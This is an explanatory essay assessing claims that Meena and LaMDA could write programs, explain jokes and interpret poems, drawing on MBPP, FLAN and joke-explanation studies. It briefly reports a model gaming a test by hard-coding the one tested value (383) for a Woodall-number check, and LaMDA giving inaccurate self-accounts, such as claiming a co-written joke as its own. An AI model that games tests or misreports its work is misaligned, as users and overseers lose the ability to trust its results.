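The share of problems solved rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters across all model sizes, with no sign of flattening. Fine-tuning on the 374 reserved problems added about 10 percentage points at most sizes. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the models had already learned much of what they needed in pre-training.

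The results also depended a good deal on the prompt. The largest model solved 43% of the test set when the prompt contained no solved problems and 55% when it contained one. Adding a second and third made little difference. The choice of examples mattered greatly. The headline score comes from the best set the researchers tried, and many other sets led to far lower scores. Failed answers often mentioned a data structure from one of the examples that was irrelevant to the new problem.

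Even the smallest models wrote syntactically valid Python about 80% of the time. When the largest model failed, its code usually ran but gave a wrong result, as LaMDA's reversal function does when given a list.

### What the model found easy and hard

A wrong program can pass all three tests. One MBPP problem asked for a function to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. None of its tests used a string with more than two occurrences of the character, and every answer the researchers inspected deleted all of them. To see how common this was, they wrote harder tests for 50 of the problems. The model's answers to 33 of the 50 had passed the original tests, and 29 of those also passed the harder ones. About one in eight of the reported successes would therefore probably fail stricter tests.

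In rare cases, the model wrote a function that passed the tests without solving the problem. One problem was to check whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). Only one of the three tests used a real Woodall number, 383, and the model wrote a function that checked whether the input was 383. The model did almost as well when the prompt showed one test instead of three, so it can't have depended much on copying from the tests.

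It did best on single operations, such as finding the larger of two numbers, and on common interview questions. It did worst on problems with several conditions, on specialised mathematics, and on unusual problems that resemble a common one. When asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, it returned the largest digit. When asked to reverse only the vowels in a string, it found all the vowels.

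In these last mistakes, the model seems to have followed the familiar exercise that shared the most words with the request. It did solve some odd problems, like the one about reversed numbers, so the mistakes don't mean that it had stored whole solutions. But it did better the closer a request was to what programmers often ask for.

Austin and colleagues also used 23,914 arithmetic word problems, whose solutions are short programs without loops. In one, two people start 15 kilometres apart at 4 pm and walk towards each other at 2 and 3 kilometres an hour. The model's program adds the speeds, divides 15 by the sum and adds the result to 4, which gives 7 pm. Given a few examples, the largest model solved a third of the test problems in Python. After fine-tuning on more than 19,000 problems, it solved 81%. Writing a program helps because the model only has to choose the right operations and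 Python does the arithmetic, whereas LaMDA had to do the subtraction in the apples question itself and got 6.

### Hints from a person

Agüera y Arcas used LaMDA in conversation, where a user can point out a mistake and ask again. Austin and colleagues tested this kind of correction with 50 of the edited problems. Participants could give the model up to four one-sentence hints, which could mention Python names but not include large pieces of code.

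The model's first answer was correct for 30% of the problems. One hint from a participant raised this to 55%, and four hints raised it to over 65%. A single hint helped more than letting the model make five attempts without help. With hints, the model also solved ten problems that it had been unable to solve without them.

In one exchange, the model had to write a function that checks whether a list contains duplicates. Its first version used two loops to compare every item with every item, including itself, so it reported a duplicate in every list that wasn't empty. The user told the model to start the second loop one place after the first loop's current position. The model made exactly that change, and the new function is correct.

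In another exchange, about sorting the rows of a table by their sums, the user suggested Python's built-in `sorted` function. The model replied that it wasn't familiar with it, but after a two-sentence explanation it used the function in a single line that passed the tests. `sorted` is among the most common functions in Python, and the model's training data included many pages about programming. Like Meena's line about studying marine biology in Hawaii, the reply shouldn't be taken as a report of what the model had learned.

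The model was worse at returning to an earlier version when a user asked for it. It often failed, and it lost track more as the conversation grew longer.

To give the hints, someone had to read the code and find the fault, which is much of the work of programming. In the duplicates example, the user had already solved the problem, and the model only had to write the correction. But the model could turn an English sentence into the right change to a program, which no earlier chatbot could do. A user who knew some programming could have got a working function from LaMDA's network far more often than with a single try.

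### Predicting what a program does

Austin and colleagues then reversed the task by giving the largest model a correct function from MBPP and asking it to predict the function's output for a particular input. A programmer who can write a five-line function can usually work this out on paper.

The model was right 16.4% of the time when the prompt contained only the code, and 28.8% of the time when it also contained two examples of inputs and outputs. With the two examples and no code, the model was right 27.2% of the time, so adding the code raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, even though the code alone determines the answer. When the model had to give the correct output for two inputs, its score with code alone fell to 8.6%, and no combination of code, description and examples raised it above 13%.

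Fine-tuning the model on this task helped only a little, raising its score when given only the code from 16.4% to 20.8%. Austin and colleagues held that a model must be able to predict simple outputs before it can be said to understand the programs it writes. They conceded that their test was perhaps slightly unfair, since they had not trained the model on a large collection of program runs.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) offered a partial explanation later that year in *Show Your Work*. A Transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, however hard the problem is. If it has to answer immediately, it can't do more computation for a loop that runs ten times than for one that runs twice. They therefore trained the same 137-billion-parameter model to use a "scratchpad", where it wrote out each line of the program as Python would execute it, with the values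 of the variables after each step.

The researchers tested the scratchpad on the 212 MBPP problems whose steps would fit into the model's output, and counted a problem as solved only if the model got all three outputs right. The model solved 10.3% without a scratchpad. With a scratchpad and only the small MBPP training set to learn from, it solved 5.1%. The score rose to 26.6% when the researchers added three kinds of training material: runs of programs that the model had generated, runs of programs that people had submitted to coding websites, and about 9 million examples of single lines of code.

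Nye and colleagues showed that the model failed partly because it had to answer in one step, and that a change in training could fix some of the failures without a larger network. This fits Agüera y Arcas's talk of "tweaking". But even with the scratchpad and the extra training, the model failed on nearly three quarters of these short programs, and its score for writing programs fell from 62% to 54%.

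### Whether Meena could do this

The evidence so far concerns LaMDA or its underlying network. Agüera y Arcas credits Meena with the same ability, but there is no published transcript of Meena writing a working function, and no published test of whether it could. The four conversations that Adiwardana and colleagues chose to illustrate Meena are about a bird in an office, films, philosophy and cows.

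Meena's training data makes the claim doubtful. Its filter kept only messages with at least 70% letters. LaMDA's working string reversal, laid out in the usual way, has 85 letters among 145 characters, or 59%, so the filter would have removed it. If the filter ignored spaces and line breaks, which the paper doesn't specify, the share rises to 76% and the filter would have kept the function. It would have removed the function that checks for reversed numbers either way, because that one has only 68% letters even when spaces don't count. A message that was mostly prose could still have carried a line of code past the filter, so Meena probably learned from some fragments of code, but it had no tutorials or programming sites to learn from.

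Meena's size is a weaker objection. A five-line function would probably have fitted within its 128-token limit, and much smaller networks have since learned to program well. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained specifically for code, solves 51% of MBPP problems on the first try. That is more than three times LaMDA's score, with about a ninetieth of the parameters. Some of the advantage may come from training on the test itself, because MBPP has been public since 2021. But the gap is wide enough to show that training data matters a great deal, and Meena's contained hardly any code.

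The team gave Meena more data before and after renaming it LaMDA, so a version trained on programming pages may have been called Meena inside Google for a while. There appears to be no public record of such a version. On the available evidence, the working functions that Agüera y Arcas remembers most likely came from LaMDA.

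## Explaining jokes and analysing poems

Agüera y Arcas's recollections about jokes and poems are harder to test than LaMDA's string-reversing function, which anyone can run to see whether it works. In the Poggio Lab interview he said Meena and LaMDA could "analyze a short poem" and "tell a joke and explain why it was funny". Google published a number of the two models' jokes, but there appears to be no published transcript in which either model explains a joke or analyses a poem. The evidence on those points therefore has to come from similar cases and a later model.

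### What explaining a joke involves

A chatbot that seems to have a sense of humour may be repeating a joke from its training text, making up a new one, recognising that something is a joke, or explaining why it is funny. Repeating a joke takes only memory, and simple programs were making up new ones long before LaMDA. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) note in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* that early systems created puns by filling in templates.

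Another program writes captions for cartoons in *The New Yorker*. According to *Bot Comic*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it separates the normal parts of a picture from the odd ones and bases the caption on the contrast. For a picture of a salesman showing off a new car with cat-like legs, it might write "just listen to that baby purr". This is a pun, since engines and cats both purr, but the program does nothing except write captions, so a decent joke is weak evidence of any wider ability.

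Recognising jokes can also be easier than it seems. Researchers have trained many programs to distinguish jokes from other text, and Loakman and colleagues warn that such programs can learn incidental signals. For instance, a program might do well by detecting that a text consists of a short question and a short answer.

Someone who explains a joke has to commit to much more. Loakman and colleagues give the example of a person who swallows food colouring. The doctor says there is no harm done, but the patient feels they have "dyed a little inside". To explain the joke, one has to say that "dyed" sounds like "died", that people say they died a little inside when something dismays them, and that food colouring really does dye things. A reader can check each point and notice if one is missing.

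A model may produce even a correct explanation partly by imitation, because people post explanations of jokes on the web as well as jokes. One website, ExplainTheJoke.com, is devoted to them and mostly covers simple puns. An explanation is better evidence of understanding than a joke is, and the evidence is strongest when the joke being explained is new.

### Meena's jokes

Meena's best-known joke, "Horses go to Hayvard", came in a conversation about cows. The user called cows smart, and Meena replied that it had heard they go to college. It added that one had gone to Harvard and, when asked what the cow had studied, answered "Bovine sciences". The joke was its reply when the user then asked whether horses go to Harvard.

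Adiwardana and colleagues chose this conversation for their paper and describe it as a joke that Meena made over several turns. They couldn't find the joke in the training data, but a Google spokesperson told *Bot Comic* that the word "Hayvard" occurred there once, as a pun after a mention of horses. Meena may therefore have learned the pun from that example and supplied only the timing.

The user also contributed to the timing, because the joke depended on someone asking about horses after Meena introduced the idea of cows at Harvard. The user remarked that Meena seemed to have led up to it, but Meena's method for choosing a reply did not consider what the user might ask next.

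Meena then told the user, "You were trying to steer it elsewhere, I can see it." *Bot Comic* counts this as a second pun, since a steer is also a castrated bull. But people often talk about steering a conversation, and the transcript doesn't show whether the pun was deliberate or a coincidence. The user didn't ask Meena what was funny about Hayvard or "steer", and the answer would have been the evidence Agüera y Arcas needs for his claim.

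Readers can easily see jokes where there are none. In one of ten conversations that the developers picked at random, a user talked about learning to surf, and Meena said it lived in southern Arizona, "so there's plenty of surfing to be had". Arizona has no coast, so the line reads like a deadpan joke, but Meena probably just made up a home and got the geography wrong, since it told another user that it lived in Wisconsin. Another line was funny but may not have been original. Asked whether it had ever tried a mechanical keyboard, Meena answered, "Once you go clack, you never go back", which sounds like a slogan that keyboard enthusiasts already had.

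Daniel De Freitas, who had started the Meena project, told *Bot Comic* how such jokes might arise from training. Early on, the model improves its predictions by repeating common words. Later it learns to echo the user's question, and then to vary the echo. If asked whether it likes pizza, it might reply that it likes pizza but doesn't like pizza. Eventually it produces something like "I like pizza, but I try not to eat it everyday". Perhaps nobody ever wrote that exact sentence, but it resembles what many people wrote.

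De Freitas called all of these strategies cheating. He said the cow and horse jokes could be seen as just a more refined version of the same thing, though many people would call it generalisation by that stage. He admitted that this account was hand-wavy. It does fit the Hayvard joke, which takes the pattern of the earlier replies and changes one word. It also suggests how the method could fail, because a model can vary a pattern without keeping the part that made it work.

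In another conversation in the same paper, the user said they were depressed and asked for a really lame joke. Meena replied with a joke about what the farmer said when he lost his tractor ("Where is my tractor?"), which suits the request well. Soon afterwards, Meena correctly told the stock joke about the scarecrow who won an award because he was "outstanding in his field".

Five of Meena's next six replies used the same punchline, about being outstanding in one's field. Meena gave this as the reason the chicken crossed the road and the reason a mouse was trapped in a bag. When the user wrote that they seemed to have broken Meena, it replied that it had broken the user, "Because you were outstanding in your field!"

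The scarecrow joke works because "outstanding in his field" has two meanings that both apply. The scarecrow excels at his work, which explains the award, and he is out standing in a field, where scarecrows belong. Neither meaning relates to a chicken crossing a road. Meena's version kept the riddle form and the wording of the answer but lost the connection between question and answer, which an explanation of the joke would have to describe.

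Adiwardana and colleagues published this conversation as an especially bad case of repetition and the Hayvard one as an especially good conversation, so neither shows how Meena usually performed. The later rule against repeating earlier turns, which worked by comparing strings of words, would have removed most of the scarecrow replies. The full version of Meena could therefore look better at jokes without understanding any better why they work.

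A model could also be able to tell a joke well but not explain it, or vice versa. The scarecrow conversation is the closest thing in the published record to a test of whether Meena followed its own joke, and Meena did poorly. It doesn't prove that Meena would have failed if someone had asked it about the word "field".

### LaMDA's jokes

LaMDA could also produce stock jokes. When a user asked for a good one about AI, it gave the one about no programmers being needed to screw in a light bulb because that is a hardware issue. In a demonstration of safety tuning, a request for filthy jokes produced a clean one about how many tickles it takes to make an octopus laugh. The usual answer is "ten tickles", which sounds like "tentacles". LaMDA's answer was "Tentacles", so the joke works only if the reader says it aloud and hears the number.

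Thoppilan and colleagues also published what they call an original pun. LaMDA was playing a Weddell seal, and a user mentioned the singer Seal. The user then imagined a seal singing Seal while stamping a seal on a sealed envelope that contained sealer. LaMDA called this "A seal-ception within a seal" and said it would watch that movie. The ending "-ception" comes from *Inception*, a 2010 film about dreams inside dreams, and people online add it to words for all kinds of things that contain themselves.

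The reply is apt because it matches the nesting in the user's sentence, and the remark about a movie fits the source of the suffix. But the user had already found five uses for one word, and LaMDA only had to add a common ending to it. LaMDA then praised the user for suggesting the movie. The user pointed out that the movie had been LaMDA's idea, and LaMDA apologised for the misunderstanding.

In another conversation LaMDA played the same seal and apparently missed an easier pun. After it described how fur protects a seal, the user asked whether it needed any extra "sealant". LaMDA answered that seals have plenty of natural protection from their fur and fat. A person might have ignored the pun too, so this isn't a clear failure. But the two conversations give no reason to think that LaMDA could reliably spot a play on the word "seal", even when it was playing one.

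LaMDA and a user wrote its most elaborate joke together, as numbered lines of computer code. The user began with a basic program that walked into a bar, a pun on BASIC, a programming language that traditionally numbers its lines. LaMDA added "and said", and the user had the program ask what happens when you forget a line. LaMDA wrote that the bartender replied, and when the user asked for the punchline, LaMDA gave the reply as "sorry it's not my fault, I was written by the lowest bidder!"

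This joke is better than the seal pun because LaMDA wrote the punchline. The user's last line was a complaint about missing code. LaMDA's answer makes the bartender a program too, and a program written by the lowest bidder might well have a line missing. The lowest-bidder remark is an old joke about contractors, but it fits here. LaMDA then said it had come up with the joke by itself. When the user mentioned having helped, it replied "a little help, but still my joke".

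An exchange in Agüera y Arcas (2022), *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, is harder to classify. After LaMDA's suggestion to talk about puppies and kittens instead of grim things, he asked how these animals were not slaves. LaMDA's reply, a question about whether he meant "slaves to our love", may be a witty dodge or a misreading. He explained that he meant pets have little freedom, and the conversation moved on to neutering.

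LaMDA's developers had also trained it towards this sort of reply, since wit counted towards the interestingness score that helped to rank its candidate replies. That score favoured a joke over a plain answer, but no comparable score rewarded explaining a joke. None of the users in these conversations asked LaMDA why something was funny.

### PaLM's explanations

Google did publish joke explanations by a later model, PaLM, which it announced in April 2022, less than three months after the LaMDA paper. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as LaMDA. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) wrote in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that it could provide "high quality explanations for novel jokes not found on the web".

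The researchers first showed PaLM two jokes with explanations. They then gave it a new joke, with the instruction "Explain this joke" and a marker for where the joke began, as The Decoder's *Google PaLM* describes. The prompt therefore identified the text as a joke and included examples of explanations, so PaLM only had to find the reason the joke was funny.

The developers wrote all the test jokes themselves, so the wording and subjects were new. The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it's great at analyzing them* (2022) quotes them as saying that the jokes share abstract premises with existing ones, such as wordplay and the reversal of expectations. The developers wrote the two worked examples before testing any jokes and didn't adjust them afterwards. They also had the model take the most probable token at every step, which gives the same answer each time, so they couldn't generate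 several explanations and publish the best one. It is less clear whether they published every joke they tried.

In one of the jokes, Google hires an eloquent whale for its TPU team, and the whale shows the team how to communicate between two pods. SuperDataScience's *PaLM*, a podcast episode, includes a reading of PaLM's explanation. The explanation starts with the fact that TPUs are a type of chip Google uses for deep learning, which a listener needs to know to follow the joke. It then gives two meanings of "pod", a group of TPUs and a group of whales, and applies both to the whale.

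This explanation of the pun is correct. PaLM had to supply both definitions of "pod" itself, because the joke never says what a pod is. It also correctly identified "pod" as the word the joke depends on, although "communicate", "team" and "hired" also have more than one use.

PaLM's explanation is accurate but not quite complete, because it leaves out why anyone at Google would make this joke in 2022. The company had just trained PaLM across two TPU pods, and the announcement listed getting the pods to work together among its achievements. PaLM could hardly have learned this from text written before its own training, though a colleague of the developers would have seen the reference at once.

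VICE's *Google Is Teaching AI to Explain Your Jokes to You* gives another example. The joke is a question about the difference between a zebra and an umbrella, and the answer is that one is a striped animal related to horses and the other keeps the rain off. PaLM's explanation was that this is an anti-joke, that the answer is obvious, and that "the joke is that you were expecting a funny answer".

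The explanation is clumsily worded but correct, and in one respect it is more impressive than the one about the whale. A model that had only learned to look for words with two meanings might have invented a pun here. PaLM had to recognise that there was no pun and that the humour depends on its absence. Meena produced the same type of anti-joke in 2020, about the farmer who lost his tractor, and by 2022 PaLM could explain how one works.

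A third joke shows how hard it can be to judge an explanation. The speaker isn't afraid of reading *War and Peace*, having once had to review the "CL" for an intern's whole project on the intern's last day. At Google, a CL is a change to the code that someone else has to check. PaLM correctly explained the joke as being about reviewing code, which it described as even more daunting than reading a very long book. When an outside user gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the same prompt, it interpreted CL as "command line" and so got the explanation wrong.

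People who discussed this joke online also disagreed about why it was funny. Some thought the intern had written far too much code, others that the code was very bad, and others that he had saved it all for the last day. When people disagree like this, a model's explanation can be reasonable without being the right one.

PaLM's explanations are the best evidence that a language model of this period could explain jokes it had not seen before. They impressed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had used jokes as a criterion. They support Agüera y Arcas's claim only indirectly, since PaLM was much larger than LaMDA and had two worked examples in its prompt. But one reader of the outside user's results thought that GPT-3, which was much closer to LaMDA in size, had done better on the jokes than expected, though worse than PaLM. LaMDA could quite plausibly explain an easy pun some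 of the time. The claim is much harder to believe for Meena, which had a fiftieth as many parameters as LaMDA and could lose track of its own punchline within two turns.

### Testing explanations on 600 jokes

To measure how often a model explains jokes correctly, researchers need a large set of jokes, rather than a few well-chosen ones, and an agreed way to mark the answers. Hessel and colleagues built an early benchmark of this kind in 2022 from the caption contests in *The New Yorker*. One of its tasks was to explain why a winning caption was funny. In the final version of their paper, judges preferred explanations by people to those by GPT-4 in more than two thirds of cases, even though GPT-4 had a written description of each cartoon.

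Loakman and colleagues wanted to know whether results on simple puns carry over to other jokes. They collected 600 jokes, 150 of each of four types. The puns came from a research dataset, and the others were highly rated jokes posted on Reddit between 2008 and 2019.

| Type of joke | Example | What an explanation has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pun on one word with two meanings | Someone "croaked" | To croak is to speak hoarsely and also, in slang, to die |
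| Pun on words that sound alike | Food colouring leaves a person "dyed" inside | "Dyed" sounds like "died" |
| General joke | A father compared to a boomerang | The stereotype of the father who leaves and never comes back |
| Topical joke | New Teslas come with "an Elon Musk" instead of a new car smell | Musk runs Tesla, and musk is also a scent |

The researchers asked eight models to explain each joke in about 100 words. Unlike PaLM, the models got no worked examples. For comparison, the researchers had written their own explanations of all the jokes, which three students checked. One of the researchers, who has degrees in linguistics, then spent about 40 hours marking all 4,800 answers.

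Each explanation received up to five points for accuracy and up to five for completeness. It lost accuracy points for false statements and completeness points for leaving out something a listener needs. A model that correctly identified a joke as a pun on a certain word but didn't give the word's two meanings might score 5 for accuracy and 2 for completeness. On this scale, PaLM's account of the whale would score very well for accuracy and lose perhaps a point for completeness.

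Marking explanations is partly a matter of opinion. Two other people re-marked 320 of the answers, and Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement that Meena's developers had used, was 0.57 for accuracy and 0.55 for completeness. That is moderate agreement, though better than the agreement on Meena's replies. When the researchers reduced the marks to pass or fail, the new markers agreed with the original one about 80% of the time.

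None of the eight models could reliably explain all four types of joke. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored highest for both accuracy and completeness. The models generally scored lower for completeness than for accuracy, so they were more likely to leave out an important detail than to misread the joke altogether. Two of the models had learned to reason step by step before answering, and they did worse than most of the other six. This extra training helps with mathematics and code, but it didn't help here, at least in the small and medium-sized versions that the researchers used.

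The researchers also noticed that models made mistakes about how words sound. A language model learns from spelling, which records pronunciation only indirectly. It can learn from text that people treat "dyed" and "died" as a pair, but the text doesn't include their sounds. LaMDA's "Tentacles" may reflect the same weakness, although people misspell that punchline too.

These jokes were old enough that many could have appeared in the models' training data, and the topical ones refer to events that every model's data should have covered. The test therefore measures whether a model can connect a joke with the knowledge behind it, not whether it can handle something wholly new, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

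The study also gives a rough idea of what LaMDA could do. All eight models were at least two years newer than LaMDA, and if they were unreliable, LaMDA must have been too. That doesn't contradict Agüera y Arcas, who said only that the early models had these abilities "in a minimal form", but it does mean that it matters which jokes he tried and how often the explanation was wrong. The models of late 2026 are at least a year and a half newer than the ones in the study, so its scores set no limit on what they can do.

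### Reading a poem

Writing verse, paraphrasing a poem, naming its devices, and offering a reading supported by the text are also different tasks for a model. William Blake's "The Sick Rose", which at 34 words would fit even in Meena's memory of 128 tokens, shows how much they differ. Someone paraphrasing it would say that an invisible worm has flown through a storm at night, found a rose's bed and begun to kill the rose. Someone naming its devices would say that the speaker addresses the flower as a person and rhymes "joy" with "destroy".

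A reading is a claim about the poem, for example that it is about a love that does harm because it is hidden. The words "invisible", "night" and "dark secret love" support this reading. Another reader might object that Blake calls the bed one of "crimson joy", so the rose was perhaps not so innocent before the worm arrived. The text can be evidence for or against a reading, just as the double meaning of "pod" is evidence for PaLM's explanation of the whale joke.

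Even a good chatbot reading of this Blake poem would show little, because people have published so many readings of it. Agüera y Arcas says the material he used was absent from the training data, but he doesn't name the poem or repeat what the model said about it. In his 2022 essay, he wrote that models like LaMDA could at times draw parallels, combine ideas and produce short coherent narratives. He thought longer works would need criticism and revision that such a model couldn't carry out in a single reply. A few sentences about a short poem would fall within the range he describes.

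The closest thing to a poem in the LaMDA paper is a story the chatbot told in French, in eight short lines without rhyme or regular metre. A boy, a girl and a dog are in the woods. He offers the dog plenty of treats, and the dog goes to eat them. Winter arrives, and he turns into a beaver. It is hot, and summer arrives.

The user asked for the story in German, then in English, and then asked why it was so strange. LaMDA replied that the story had to be translated literally, and that "certain cultural terms do not have a direct translation". This explanation is wrong, though it sounds sensible after two translations. The story was just as strange in French. It is strange because someone turns into a beaver for no stated reason, nobody reacts, and the girl does nothing.

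LaMDA had also made a translation mistake. In the German version, the beaver became a "Stoffratte", which is not a German word for any animal and would mean something like "cloth rat". But the beaver is back in the English version, which the user was reading when they asked the question. LaMDA's explanation therefore fits the conversation around the story better than it fits the story. The user had directly asked why a text has its effect, which is what explaining a joke or analysing a poem requires, and LaMDA failed to answer correctly.

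LaMDA did better in a 2022 conversation with Lemoine, who offered the transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, in support of his claim that LaMDA was sentient. He asked the chatbot to interpret a Zen koan, a short, puzzling exchange that Zen teachers use to instruct students. In the koan, a monk asks Kegon how an enlightened person returns to the ordinary world. Kegon replies that a broken mirror never reflects again and that fallen flowers never go back to the old branches.

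LaMDA said it had never heard this koan. It then suggested that enlightenment can never go away, and that a wise person can return to the ordinary state, but only to help others, before going back into enlightenment. The first part is a good reading, because Kegon's broken mirror and fallen flowers both describe something that can't be undone. The rest contradicts the text, because it has a person moving back and forth between the two states. The idea of returning to help others is common in Buddhist writing, which may be where LaMDA got it.

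Lemoine next asked what the broken mirror meant. LaMDA answered that enlightenment is "something you can't unlearn once you have acquired it", just as you can't repair a broken mirror. This answer is clear, correct and tied to the image. He then asked what breaks when a person becomes enlightened. LaMDA gave the sensible and traditional answer that it is the self, and added that this is hard for people who identify with their bodies.

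This is the best published evidence that LaMDA could analyse something like a short poem. It explained an image in its own words and gave a better answer when the question was more precise. But Lemoine's questions supplied part of the interpretation. He picked out the mirror, and his last question assumed that enlightenment resembles something breaking. Neither he nor LaMDA mentioned the flowers again.

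Lemoine had also combined several sessions into one conversation and edited some of the questions, though not LaMDA's replies. LaMDA's statement that it had never heard the koan is no more reliable than its statement, a few lines earlier, that it had read and enjoyed *Les Misérables*.

LaMDA listed justice and injustice, compassion, God, redemption and self-sacrifice as themes of *Les Misérables*. To illustrate injustice, it cited the episode in which a factory supervisor mistreats Fantine, who has nowhere else to go. Literature teachers ask for this kind of answer, a theme supported by a passage, but any study guide to the novel would supply the same theme and perhaps the same passage.

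Lemoine's follow-up question, why the episode shows injustice, was more revealing. LaMDA's answer was that Fantine is trapped and can't escape without risking everything, which describes a misfortune but not necessarily an injustice. In the novel, the supervisor dismisses Fantine because she has a child and no husband, but LaMDA's replies left this out. As with the koan, LaMDA got the general theme right but connected it only loosely to the text.

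Lemoine's colleague then asked LaMDA to write a fable about its own life, with animals as the characters. In the story, a monster with human skin tries to eat the animals of a forest. A wise old owl is afraid but stares the monster down, and afterwards the animals bring the owl their problems. LaMDA's comments on the story are of special interest because it had just written the text, so no study guide to it could exist.

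LaMDA said the moral of the story was "Helping others is a noble endeavor" and identified itself with the owl, which had stood up for the animals' rights. The story supports both answers, though courage would have been at least as good a moral. LaMDA said the monster represented all the difficulties that come along in life.

That answer would suit the monster in almost any fable. It leaves out this monster's one unusual feature, its human skin, which is hard to overlook in a story that a chatbot tells two engineers about its own life. By the standard Meena's developers used, LaMDA's account of the monster makes sense but isn't specific.

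## What it means for a task to be absent from the training data

LaMDA made up its fable about the owl and the monster during the conversation, so the story was new. But the web has many fables with a wise animal, a threat and a moral at the end. Whether the task was in LaMDA's training data depends on whether we define it as explaining this particular story or explaining a fable.

Agüera y Arcas's claim has the same ambiguity. In the Poggio Lab interview he said that Meena and LaMDA could write a function "that did not appear in the training data", which is a claim about one piece of code. Moments later he said they could do things that were "absolutely not in the training data", by which he seems to have meant whole kinds of task. He didn't mention anyone searching the data for either.

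### Four kinds of absence

A task can be absent from the training data in at least four ways. The exact text may be absent, meaning no document has the same words in the same order. The particular problem may be absent, meaning no document poses and solves it in any wording. The type of task may be absent, meaning the data has no solved examples of anything similar. Or the skill may be absent, meaning nothing in the data would help anyone learn to do the task.

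Reversing a string, which LaMDA managed in Python, can be new in any of these ways, depending on the details of the request.

| What is absent | A request that is new in this way | What the data may still contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact text | Reverse a string, using a variable called `walrus_7` | The same function with other names |
| The particular problem | Reverse a string, but leave every third character where it is | Ordinary reversals, and other code that treats every third item differently |
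| The type of task | Reverse a string in a programming language that the user has just invented and described | Programs in real languages, and manuals that explain them |
| The skill | Reverse a string, after training on text with no code and nothing about the order of letters or objects | Nothing that helps |

New text is very easy to produce. LaMDA's vocabulary had 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000^40, or about 10^180, possible strings the length of a 40-token function. LaMDA's dataset had 2.81 trillion tokens, so it contained fewer than 3 × 10^12 of these strings. Nearly all the possible strings are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber those in the data. A student who copies a solution and renames the variables has also written something that appears nowhere else.

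At the other extreme, a model can't reasonably be expected to use a skill that its data does nothing to teach. A person who had never come across the idea of order couldn't reverse a string either. For Agüera y Arcas's claim to be both interesting and possible, it has to be about new problems or new types of task.

The boundaries between types of task are partly a matter of choice. Reversing only the vowels in a string could count as its own type, as string handling, or as more programming. So two people can agree on what a dataset contains and still disagree about whether a task was new to the model.

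### Searching the data

Adiwardana and colleagues wrote that they "were unable to find" Meena's Hayvard joke in the data, but they didn't explain how they had searched 40 billion words or what would have counted as finding it. A search for the whole exchange could find nothing even though the pun itself, as Google's spokesperson later said, appeared once. Since Meena went through its dataset 164 times, it had 164 chances to learn the word from that single example.

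Austin and colleagues checked more systematically whether the pre-training data of LaMDA's network already contained solutions to the 974 programming problems they had collected. For each problem, they looked for the document that shared the most lines with the crowdworker's own solution. They ignored spaces at the beginning and end of a line, and left out lines that appeared more than twice in the problem set, since those were likely to be stock phrases such as `return`.

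Only 32 of the problems (3.3%) had more than half of their lines in any one place in the training data. For 91.5%, the best match was one or two lines, so it is unlikely that the model solved most of them by reproducing a page that a crowdworker had also copied.

But the search could miss a solution that was in the training data. Lines had to match exactly, so `reversed += input_str[i]` and `result += s[i]` would count as different, although they do the same thing. A page that solved the same problem by another method wouldn't have matched either.

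The search also skipped conversational data, which made up half of LaMDA's pre-training text and could have included code, since people post code on forums. The search is therefore good evidence that the text of the solutions was mostly new, but weaker evidence that the problems were new.

### Holding back a type of task

A more direct approach is to decide in advance what to leave out of a model's training data. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, September 2021) did this with the pre-trained version of LaMDA. The study came out in the same year as Agüera y Arcas's late-night chats, and De Freitas helped start the project.

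The researchers collected 62 public datasets for training and testing language programs and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task. One cluster was translation, another was deciding whether a review is positive or negative, and a third was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

For each dataset, the researchers wrote ten templates that turned its examples into plain instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. Some templates reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of a judgment on one. The researchers then fine-tuned the 137-billion-parameter network on the instructions and correct answers, a method they called instruction tuning, and named the result FLAN.

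To test FLAN on a type of task, the researchers removed the whole cluster of datasets for that task from the tuning data, so each cluster they tested needed its own tuned model. The model tested on natural language inference, for example, was tuned without any natural language inference datasets. The researchers also removed the paraphrase cluster from its tuning data, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is so close to deciding whether one follows from the other. Removing whole clusters was stricter than the practice in many earlier studies, which called a task unseen if only the particular dataset was missing.

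FLAN then had to follow an instruction without worked examples, which researchers call the zero-shot setting. The table gives a few of the results as percentages of correct answers, except for translation, where the score (BLEU, from 0 to 100) measures how many short word sequences the model's version shares with a human translation. FLAN's scores are averages over several wordings of the instruction.

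| Task | Pre-trained LaMDA | GPT-3 | FLAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions with four choices (OpenBookQA) | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? Two choices (RTE) | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
| The same, with harder examples and three choices (ANLI R3) | 39.3 | 34.5 | 47.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| Fill a gap with one of two nouns (Winogrande) | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |

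GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known language model at the time, had 175 billion parameters, somewhat more than FLAN. FLAN did better on 20 of the 25 datasets in a comparison without worked examples. On ten, it did better even than GPT-3 with worked examples. These counts slightly overstate FLAN's performance because they use whichever wording of the instruction had done best on separate development data. GPT-3 was also trained on different and much less text, so the comparison with pre-trained LaMDA better shows what the tuning did.

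The tuning did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, and FLAN beat the pre-trained model on only three of seven such tasks. Wei and colleagues reasoned that an instruction adds almost nothing when pre-training has already taught the model to do the task. Removing the instructions from the tuning examples lowered the model's average over four held-out task clusters from 55.2 to 37.3.

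These results suggest that the tuning mostly taught the network to recognise which task an instruction described, and that the network already had much of the ability to do it. The network did generalise, because it followed instructions for types of task it had not been tuned on. But those types were absent only from the tuning data. The pre-training data had more than two trillion tokens from the web, where quizzes with answers, translated pages and arguments about whether one claim follows from another are all common.

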